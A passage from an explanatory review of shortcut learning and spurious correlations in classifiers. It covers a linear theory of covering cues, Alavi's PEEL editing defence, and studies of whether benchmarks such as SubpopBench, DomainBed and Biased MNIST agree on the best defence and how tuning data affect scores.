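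| Background reversed | 1 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 1 |
| Object reversed | 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 1 |
| Both reversed | 1 − 2 − 2.5 = −3.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | 1 |

Covering the object lowers the background-reversed group's margin from +1.5 to −1, so the classifier now gets that group wrong, but the worst margin rises from −3.5 to −1. The background's salience stays at 2. In the background-reversed group, the object had favoured the right answer and outweighed the misleading background, and the edits removed that help. In the group with both cues reversed, the object had favoured the wrong answer, so removing it raised the margin.

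Because the margin is a sum, covering a cue with salience s lowers it by s in groups where the cue matched the label and raises it by s in groups where the cue was reversed. A group where the cue matched goes from right to wrong if its margin was above zero but no greater than s. In the worst group, every uncovered cue is reversed, so the margin is s_core minus the sum of those cues' saliences, and covering another cue always raises it.

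A higher worst margin does not always help in practice. In the example, the classifier gets three of the four groups right without edits, but only two after the defence covers the object. If the groups were equally common in use, accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%, while worst-group accuracy would stay at 0%. The classifier gets every group right only when the defence covers both cues.

Full coverage is not always necessary, though. The model classifies every group correctly as long as the core feature outweighs the uncovered cues combined. With a core salience of 3, covering only the object would be enough, because the worst margin would be 3 − 2 = 1.

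The 2023 results for GroupDRO with background labels fit this pattern, although GroupDRO reweights pictures instead of editing them. The object gap widened from −11.3 to −26.9, while the combined gap shrank from −68.5 to −56.5. But these gaps cannot show whether the model relied more on the object or only relied less on the background, since either would lower accuracy when the object is reversed.

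The theory assumes that the defence edits every training picture. When this was true in Alavi's simulations, the rule correctly predicted the direction of 99.4% of changes. When the defence edited only half of the pictures, covered cues kept some weight, and 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

### Four cues on cats and dogs

Alavi next tested the rule on an image network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs. The pictures had four added cues: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. The network scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0.0% in the worst of 16 groups.

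Worst-group accuracy stayed low until the edits covered all four cues. On average it was 0.1% with one cue covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with four. The last figure is close to the roughly 73% that a network could achieve here from the animal alone. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures dropped from 99.2% to 73.0%, because the cues had been useful there.

Defences with group labels did much worse. Just Train Twice reached 0.2% accuracy in the worst group, GroupDRO 34.4% and deep feature reweighting 43.6%. With four strong cues and 8,000 training pictures, many groups had few or no pictures, as in the earlier calculation. The undefended network had also not learned to represent the animals. When Alavi covered all four cues but retrained only the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 19.0%.

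Each of 512 comparisons added one cue to the cues a defence covered and measured accuracy on one group. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered cue matched the label and another, uncovered cue was reversed.

In groups where the edits already covered every reversed cue, covering another cue that matches the label lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came from covering the last cue, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. This contradicts the prediction that covering a matching cue would lower the margin without changing any answers. The prediction assumes that the core feature always points to the right label, but for some cats it points to "dog", and the matching cues had been correcting those errors.

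### Birds with a watermark

The second image test resembles the invented example of the photographer's signature. Alavi pasted real birds onto land or water backgrounds that matched the bird 95% of the time, then added a stock-photo watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. The network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Cues covered | Both match | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
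|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering the background reduced performance by 3.8 points when only the watermark was reversed, and covering the watermark reduced it by 5.7 points when only the background was reversed. These losses are small compared with the gains of 27 and 19 points when both cues were reversed. The network recognised the birds well, so it could usually classify them without a matching cue. CLIP showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

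Alavi also measured how strongly each feature affected the network's output. After the watermark was covered, the background mattered no more relative to the bird than it had before. The effect of reversing the background rose from 4.4 to 5.0, but the effect of swapping the bird also rose, from 9.3 to 11.2.

The linear rule predicted the direction of the effect well here, but not its size. Given the average saliences Alavi measured, it predicts that the model would already classify every group correctly. The actual losses came from a minority of pictures with unusually low margins.

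### Covering four cues out of eight

In a third experiment, Alavi tested transfer directly by adding four more cues to the cat and dog pictures: another corner patch, a small mark, a coloured stripe and a patch of checkerboard. The edits covered only the original four cues.

Accuracy rose to 100% on the groups where only covered cues were reversed. On the 15 groups where only uncovered cues were reversed, it fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of these groups got significantly worse and none improved. The other four had one reversed cue, which the other three cues could still outweigh. When Alavi covered the four new cues instead, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 48.6% on the groups where only the original cues were reversed.

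This defence would therefore have scored perfectly on a test limited to the covered cues. The loss was large because the case was deliberately hard, with a weak core feature and many strong cues. In the bird pictures, where the core feature was strong, the loss from partial coverage was only a few points. Together, the two results suggest that the danger depends less on the number of cues than on whether the core feature can outweigh those that remain.

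Having many cues also makes each one harder to detect. A natural test is to change one cue and count how often the model's answer changes. With eight cues, the other seven usually kept the answer the same, and in three of five runs this test found no shortcuts. Measuring how much the model's output changed, even when its answer stayed the same, revealed all eight in every run.

### When an edit changes the wrong thing

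These experiments used exact edits, which change only the cue. In practice, an automatic editor might replace the bird along with the background, and an automatic checker might accept the result. If the picture keeps its old label, the model then learns from an example in which the bird no longer matches the label but any cue the edits don't cover still does.

Suppose the core feature is right with probability p, and a share δ of the accepted edits reverse it. Its reliability in training is then p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. Under the linear theory with p = 95%, the model classifies every group correctly until δ reaches 7.7% if the uncovered saliences add up to 2, or 24.3% if they add up to 1, so better coverage lets it tolerate more reversed edits.

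The results on bird pictures supported this. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits wrong cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, compared with a drop from 98.2% to 96.8% when both cues were covered. But when 20% of the edits were wrong, even the model with both cues covered classified every bird as a landbird.

Alavi predicted that the model would tolerate error rates of 10% with the background covered and 50% with both covered. These figures were too high because Alavi assumed equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, when only 21% were waterbirds. Corrected limits of 3% and 21% fit the results, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the results. On the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as errors increased, without the sharp threshold that the theory predicts.

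Alavi's defence, PEEL, therefore checks its edits. It tries candidate edits and keeps those that change the model's output more than harmless changes such as mirroring the picture do. It then audits 50 accepted examples of each kind of edit, discards the kinds that alter the core feature too often, and retrains the model on edited pictures. On the bird pictures, it reached 98.2% in the worst group with the audit and 85.6% without it. In these tests the audit used the true contents of each picture, which a real user would have to check by hand or with another model.

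### Edits made by an image generator

PEEL still needs a list of candidate edits. An extended version proposes its own by comparing pictures that the classifier misclassifies or has difficulty with to those it classifies confidently. One model captions the pictures, and a language model turns the differences into guesses such as "a forest background". The system then tests each guess by editing pictures.

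Alavi tried this with two sources of edits. In one version, the language model matched its guesses to exact edits prepared for the benchmark, so the system only had to choose the right edits, not create them. In the other, an image generator made the edits. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with a dash where no exact edits exist. The last column shows the best score among defences that used group labels.

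| Benchmark | ERM | Generated edits | Exact edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with a watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | – | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | – | 44.1% |

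Generated edits beat ERM on five of the six benchmarks but did much worse than exact edits. ShortcutProbe, which makes no edits, did better on Waterbirds (85.6%) and UrbanCars (88.5%). On CelebA, where the cue is gender, the audit rejected every proposed edit in two of the three runs. The third run kept edits to beards and to a stadium background, and worst-group accuracy dropped to 35.0%.

The generator rarely damaged the birds or cars. Its main fault was that it often failed to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits altered the true background type. On the bird pictures, the system did not identify the watermark in any run with generated edits, so it covered only the background. In the run for which Alavi gives separate group scores, accuracy with the background reversed rose from 91.9% to 94.0%, while accuracy with the watermark reversed fell from 97.3% to 96.2%.

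## Do benchmarks agree on which defence is best?

Benchmarks often disagree about a defence, as they did about Alavi's generated edits. Much of the evidence comes from SubpopBench, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Change is Hard*. They ran 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, online comments, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the best three times. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

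In some SubpopBench datasets the main problem is a spurious correlation, but in others it is a rare class, a rare attribute, or a group that appears only in the test set. Without group labels, existing defences consistently beat ERM on datasets dominated by spurious correlations or rare classes. They helped little with rare attributes and did worse than ERM on missing groups. For example, balancing the data used to fit a network's last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where spurious correlations dominated and by 11.9 points where rare classes did. It made no difference with rare attributes and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with missing groups.

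### First on Waterbirds, second-worst on NICO++

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published SubpopBench scores for the case where group labels are available. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++. Across all methods, scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Even Waterbirds and CelebA, which researchers often use together, agreed only mildly.

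NICO++ is a very different test, with 60 classes of objects, animals and plants in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light. At least one of the resulting 360 groups has no training images. DFR refits the last layer on groups of equal size, so it may have had very little data. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, DFR balanced the classes instead and came top on both benchmarks. On NICO++, however, it beat ERM by only 38.0% to 35.0%, and both scores varied by about four points between runs.

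The reversal occurs with several networks. Yang and colleagues also compared DFR with ERM on eleven pretrained networks, again with group labels. DFR outperformed ERM on Waterbirds with all eleven, but on NICO++ it did better with one, tied with two and did worse with eight.

The best defence can change even on a single benchmark. DFR had the highest published Waterbirds result, at 91.0%, but when Bell and colleagues ran 22 methods themselves, LISA, which trains on blends of two images, came first with 87.0%. The published results used settings chosen by test score, whereas Bell and colleagues chose theirs on validation data, which may explain the change.

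### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue that some benchmarks are poor measures of a defence against spurious correlations, and they propose three tests:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** The benchmark must separate the methods. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
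- **Convergent validity.** Benchmarks that pose a similar problem must rank methods similarly.

The last test requires a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, for how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model with ERM and another with reweighting, and compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

K = log [P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM)]

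X and Y are the inputs and labels of that group, M_RW is the reweighted model and M_ERM is the ordinary one. If the group were a single picture, and the reweighted model gave its correct label a probability of 80% and the ordinary model 20%, K would be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. A value near zero means reweighting makes little difference, and a negative value means it makes the predictions worse.

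K depends on how strongly the cue predicts the label, how easily the model can learn the cue, and how hard the core feature is to learn. Bell and colleagues checked this by altering Waterbirds. K rose when they strengthened the link between background and label or added noise to the birds. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. Random errors in the group labels made K less sensitive to the correlation.

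The test of convergent validity plots the correlation between the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks against the pair's difference in K. A benchmark fails if its slope is near zero, because similarity in K then does not predict agreement. For Waterbirds, the correlation fell by 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in K.

The table includes two benchmarks that Bell and colleagues built as checks. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe, and a simple classifier could not tell the continents apart.

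| Benchmark and cue | K | Spread of ERM's accuracy across groups, in points | Best method and its worst-group accuracy | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | DFR, 87.8% | None |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, race and gender | 1.35 | 31.5 | CBLoss, 75.1% | None |
| Waterbirds, background | 1.32 | 12.7 | LISA, 87.0% | None |
| Citybirds, background | 1.32 | 15.6 | Reweighting, 90.5% | None |
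| CivilComments, identity group mentioned | 1.00 | 19.4 | GroupDRO, 72.5% | None |
| Coloured digits, colour | 0.80 | 35.7 | LISA, 71.1% | None |
| Animals vs. Plants, continent | 0.22 | 6.5 | GroupDRO, 91.8% | Convergent validity |
| MetaShift cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | Resampling, 80.0% | None |
| ImageNetBG, background | −0.01 | 0.7 | CRT, 78.2% | All three |
| MultiNLI, negation words | −0.15 | 10.8 | GroupDRO, 75.6% | Convergent validity |
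| NICO++, setting | −0.47 | 11.1 | Focal loss, 37.8% | None |

Eight methods each came first on at least one of the eleven benchmarks. CBLoss gives more weight to rare classes, and focal loss gives more weight to hard examples. CRT refits the last layer on balanced data, and resampling draws examples from rare groups more often. Bell and colleagues found that CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO had high scores that varied little across benchmarks.

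ImageNetBG fails partly because of how SubpopBench uses it. The SubpopBench version has no background labels, so the groups are the nine classes, and ERM does about equally well on all of them. The methods' scores also varied by only 2.2 points. But MetaShift passed the same test with a spread of just under 3 points, and Bell and colleagues set no numerical threshold between the two.

Their verdict on MultiNLI is less secure. They say that K values from ResNet50 and BERT cannot be compared, which leaves CivilComments, the only other text benchmark, to compare with MultiNLI. A single comparison cannot produce a slope, so the test must have relied on image benchmarks.

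K may also understate the problem in MultiNLI because it measures what reweighting can fix. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, reweighting did not help on MultiNLI but GroupDRO did. When Bell and colleagues recalculated K with GroupDRO instead, the two versions correlated at 0.97 overall, but one dataset could still differ. The negative K for NICO++ could likewise mean that its settings matter little, as Bell and colleagues conclude, or that reweighting works poorly with hundreds of tiny groups.

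### Choosing a defence from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset calculate its K, find the valid benchmark with the nearest K, and use the defence that did best on that benchmark. They tested this by treating each of seven benchmarks in turn as the new dataset. They also tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects whose groups are regions of the world.

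The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the recipe with that of two simpler policies, which use a single method on every benchmark. One uses GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and the other uses resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% |
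| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Coloured digits | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Mean of the eight | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The recipe did best on four of the eight datasets and tied for best on a fifth, NICO++, where it chose resampling. It beat the better of the two simple policies by 0.1 points on the coloured digits, 0.2 on CelebA, 0.4 on Dollar Street and 1.1 on Waterbirds. On MetaShift it lost to resampling by 7.7 points, which is enough to give resampling the better mean.

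MetaShift also shows that even the closest benchmark may be quite different. Its K is 0.18, and the recipe matched it with the coloured digits, whose K is 0.80. NICO++, whose K is lower than MetaShift's, was almost as close. Even a near-perfect match does not guarantee the same best defence. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same K and the same design, but LISA won on Waterbirds and reweighting won on Citybirds, where LISA scored a point less than GroupDRO.

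The recipe needs group labels for both training and test data, since K depends on a reweighted model and on knowing the worst group. Anyone with those labels could try the defences directly on their own data, but K saves computing time. It takes two trained models, whereas trying 22 methods with 16 combinations of settings each would take 352.

### What averaging hides

Researchers often deal with conflicting benchmarks by averaging them. In the SubpopBench results without group labels, DFR had the highest average worst-group accuracy (66.2%, against 59.9% for ERM), but it did worse than ERM on six of the 12 datasets. Most of its advantage came from gains of 34 points on CheXpert, 20 on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 11 on another set of chest X-rays.

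CheXpert alone accounts for nearly half of DFR's average gain, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts because DFR only balanced the classes there. Resampling and reweighting by class did nearly as well. Much of the average gain therefore came from correcting for a rare class, which a reader who saw only the average might mistake for a general ability to resist spurious correlations.

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. On CelebA with group labels, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% with ERM to 89.0%, but precision in the worse class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. MMD, which is designed to make features similar across groups, had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the methods (24.4%) and the highest precision in the worse class (90.1%). Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on other datasets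 too, and it matters in medical diagnosis, where false alarms can do harm.

### Benchmarks that reward the shortcut

Other research tests models on environments absent from training, such as a new hospital or a new style of picture. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven such datasets in a collection called DomainBed. Carefully tuned ERM did as well as the best specialised methods.

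Other researchers found that models with higher accuracy in the training environments usually had higher accuracy in the new ones too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Many took it as evidence that spurious correlations seldom do harm in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the pattern to the new environments mostly preserving the spurious correlations. They call such benchmarks misspecified because a model can rely on a shortcut and still pass.

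Suppose backgrounds match the bird in 95% of training pictures and in 90% of pictures from a new environment. A model that uses only the bird might score 85% in both, while one that also uses the background might score 97% in training and 94% in the new environment. The benchmark would rank the second model higher, and a defence that stopped that model from relying on backgrounds would appear to do harm.

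In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo describe one way to avoid this, which requires the spurious correlation to reverse in the new environment or become weak enough relative to the noise. The 2025 paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions and proves that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading datasets it audits still show accuracy on the line.

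Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the risk with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of the condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it after diagnosing it. If most patients with the condition at a new hospital also have tubes, a test there will not reveal that a model relies on the tube. The test would need to include enough untreated patients to show this.

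A benchmark without accuracy on the line is not necessarily good, since the pattern also breaks down when a shift is so severe that nothing learned in training carries over. An inverse relationship, in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution have lower accuracy after the shift, is a clearer warning. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found such relationships in Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting tumours, and in four of five other datasets, although an earlier large study had found none.

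### Subsets where better models do worse

Within a single benchmark, the model that does better on ordinary test data can do better on some shifted pictures and worse on others. In an invented example, model A scores 80% on ordinary test data and model B scores 90%. The shifted test set has 1,000 pictures. On 700 of them, A is right 70% of the time and B 90%. On the other 300, A is right 60% of the time and B 40%. The overall scores on the shifted set are 67% for A and 75% for B, which don't show that B does worse on those 300 pictures.

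Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which shifted examples each one classifies correctly. The method then gives every example j a selection weight s_j between 0 and 1 and solves

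minimise over s: corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ × (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

Here acc_ID holds the models' accuracies on ordinary test data, acc_OOD(s) holds their accuracies on the selected examples, and S is the desired number of examples. Both accuracies first go through a standard transformation. The second term keeps the subset's size close to S. The researchers then check the correlation on models that were not used in the selection.

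On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full set of 71,433 images but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. The largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of the shifted examples in CivilComments and a quarter in Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps. In PACS, where the test pictures are sketches, they made up only 6%.

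Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The method therefore does more than pick out hard examples. The result was weaker but still held when selection and checking used models with different architectures.

Even so, a negative correlation does not identify a spurious cue. Mislabelled images could also produce a negative correlation, because a more accurate model would more often give the true answer and be marked wrong. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and some medical conditions. For example, 68% of images in the subset had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full set. But most datasets had no such information, and descriptions written by AI models did not give consistent explanations.

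OODSelect compares models that differ in architecture, pretraining and settings, rather than comparing defences. It shows that an average can mislead about which model is better, but we can't infer from it how GroupDRO or DFR would rank on the selected subsets.

### Why some kinds of benchmark agree

Benchmarks may disagree because they test different kinds of change. *OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, where the test data contain new kinds of example, from correlation shift, where a familiar cue changes its relationship with the label. A defence that balances known groups suits a correlation shift, but it cannot balance a kind of example that is missing from the training data.

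*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) makes a similar argument from theory. Coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds have simple cues whose correlations change sharply, which favours defences that use groups. The changes in DomainBed are often subtler and involve many features at once. On coloured digits, more data also narrowed the gaps between methods but did not change their order. With 500 digits, ERM scored 69.0%, IRM 72.0% and a defence that trains against the colour cue 74.5%. With 2,000 digits, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 91.5%.

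If this explanation is right, benchmarks with the same design should agree better, even when their cues differ. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* provides a test. Each of its three datasets pairs a task with a different cue: handwritten digits with line thickness, fluid around the lungs with the patient's sex, and deposits in the retina with an artificial image filter. In all three, the cue matched the label in 95% of training images.

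The study compares ERM with rebalancing, a form of resampling, and with several ways of removing the cue from the network's representation. Adversarial training discourages features that would let a second classifier recover the cue. The other methods split the representation into a part for the task and a part for the cue, then penalise dependence between them, measured by distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy.

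The table shows AUROC on test data in which the correlation is reversed. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88% | 46% | 74% |
| Rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 64% | 93% |
| Adversarial training with rebalancing | 96% | 72% | 92% |
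| Distance correlation | 92% | 49% | 88% |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 98% | 85% | 97% |
| Mutual information with rebalancing | 97% | 84% | 97% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 91% | 49% | 82% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy with rebalancing | 97% | 77% | 93% |

The defences rank in mostly the same order on all three datasets. The rank correlation, calculated from these rounded scores, is 0.98 between digits and X-rays, 0.89 between digits and retinal scans, and 0.87 between X-rays and retinal scans, where 1 means an identical order. Distance correlation with rebalancing was first or tied for first on all three, and ERM was always last.

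The middle of the ranking is less stable. Rebalancing beat adversarial training by 20 points on the X-rays but scored three points lower on the retinal scans, where results varied too much between runs to establish a difference. The size of the benefit also varied, with distance correlation without rebalancing gaining 14 points over ERM on the retinal scans but only three on the X-rays.

This supports transfer between cues, but the conditions were easy. Every defence had labels for the cue, the training data always included some exceptions, and the researchers chose settings separately for each dataset.

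Defences with similar scores also produced different representations. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone scored 84%, and rebalancing combined with distance correlation scored 85%. But a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the diagnosis 67% of the time after rebalancing alone and 54% of the time after the combination. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

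## How much does a defence's score depend on the data used to tune it?

Almost every defence has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the strength of a penalty and when to stop training. Researchers usually train several versions and keep the one that does best on a tuning set. If the tuning set has group labels for the same shortcut as the test, the score depends partly on knowledge of that shortcut, even when training used no group labels.

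Researchers can use group labels to compare settings by worst-group accuracy. They can also measure it after each pass through the training data and keep the best version of the model, which is a form of early stopping. If they tune the settings on the same benchmark they report, the settings will suit that benchmark's particular cue.

Tuning defences by worst-group accuracy is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many defences and selects the final version of each by worst-group accuracy, even for those that need no group labels for training. *SpurCon* (2026), a defence for medical images, has three weights to set. Its developers tried 15 combinations on validation images of skin lesions and favoured those with high, stable worst-group accuracy.

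Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much the labels in the tuning set matter. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for ERM and six defences on each of four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They then chose settings and stopping points once by worst-group accuracy and once by average accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the datasets. Subsampling means discarding examples until all classes or groups are the same size.

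| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned on worst-group accuracy | Tuned on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Subsampling by class | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

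GroupDRO, which uses group labels in training, scored 7.0 points higher than ERM when both had group labels for tuning. Removing those labels from the tuning set lowered ERM's score by 15.6 points. Without them, Just Train Twice also went from slightly ahead of ERM to 3.5 points behind it, and subsampling by group overtook GroupDRO.

### Two settings that swap places

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a researcher is tuning a defence on Waterbirds and is choosing between a weak and a strong penalty on large weights. The true accuracies are as follows.

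| Group | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbird on land | 55% | 82% |
| Waterbird on water | 96% | 86% |
| Worst of the four groups | 55% | 82% |
| Worst group if the tuning set has no waterbirds on land | 90% | 86% |
| Average, weighted by training counts | 97.5% | 92.7% |

With all four groups in the tuning set, the researcher would choose the strong penalty. If the tuning set has no waterbirds on land, the weak penalty looks better, and the researcher would choose a model that gets 45% of those birds wrong. Tuning on average accuracy leads to the same mistake, because waterbirds on land make up so little of the data.

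### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in 2020 that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. Each dataset in their DomainBed collection has several environments, and they set aside one at a time for testing. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method, then compared three rules for choosing among them. One rule uses held-back data from the training environments, and another leaves out each training environment in turn and tests on it. The third uses data from the test environment itself. The researchers do not consider this rule valid for benchmarking, but it indicates what better tuning might achieve.

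| Data used for tuning | ERM on coloured digits | IRM on coloured digits | ERM, mean of seven datasets | Best other method, mean of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |

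On the coloured digits, IRM was either 11.7 points better than ERM or no better, depending on the tuning rule. Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. They suspected that a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning were among the reasons. Earlier defences may therefore have looked good partly because their developers compared them with a weak baseline, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the same techniques might improve some of those defences.

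Later studies limited what this result shows about shortcuts. Lynch and colleagues point out that the coloured digits are the only DomainBed dataset designed around a spurious correlation. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that ERM often wins because the spurious correlation rarely becomes harmful in the test data, a flaw they also blame for accuracy on the line. ERM's strong results in DomainBed also led Bell and colleagues to include whether ERM fails on a benchmark among their tests of it.

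*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that defences significantly outperformed ERM only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In those cases, ERM relied completely on the cue and did worse than chance once the correlation reversed. The defences did better, but still fell far short of a model trained on data without the correlation.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that tuning on data from the training environments also lowered many methods' scores in DomainBed. It finds that models with high accuracy on such data often did badly in the test environment, and attributes this largely to spurious correlations in the tuning data, which lead tuning to favour models that use the cue.

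### Biased MNIST and its seven cues

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, studied tuning together with another problem, the presence of several cues at once. Their dataset, Biased MNIST, places a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven cues accompany it:

- the digit's colour and its position in the grid
- the background colour
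- the shape and colour of distracting objects in the other cells
- the pattern and colour of a texture

Each cue has ten values, one for each digit. In training, each cue takes the value matching the digit 70% of the time and one of the other nine otherwise. In the test, it matches 10% of the time, which is no better than chance.

They compared ERM with seven defences, using the same network for every method on a given dataset. Five need labels for the cue: reweighting, GroupDRO, IRM, RUBi (which trains alongside a bias-only model) and Learning Not to Learn (LNL, a form of adversarial training). The other two, Learning from Failure and spectral decoupling, don't. Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs so that one dominant feature doesn't stop the network from learning others.

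The table gives the 2021 results of Shrestha and colleagues. For CelebA and Biased MNIST, the score is the mean accuracy over groups. For GQA-OOD, a set of questions about pictures, it is the mean of accuracy on common and rare answers. On Biased MNIST, when a defence needed cue labels, they labelled one cue at a time and averaged the seven results.

| Method | Cue labels in training | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
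|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| LNL | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Three of the five defences with cue labels gained seven or eight points on CelebA, which has one labelled cue and four groups. On the other two datasets, all five averaged lower than ERM. Learning from Failure was best on Biased MNIST and worst on CelebA.

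RUBi beat ERM in four of its seven runs on Biased MNIST, which is not visible in the averages. When it had labels for the background, it scored 47.9% and corrected for that cue, but it still relied on the cues it had no labels for. The accuracy gap between digits with matching and non-matching backgrounds fell from 31.2 points to 4.2. The gap for the digit's colour barely moved, from 35.9 to 34.2, and the gap for the shape of the distracting objects grew slightly, from 30.0 to 32.6.

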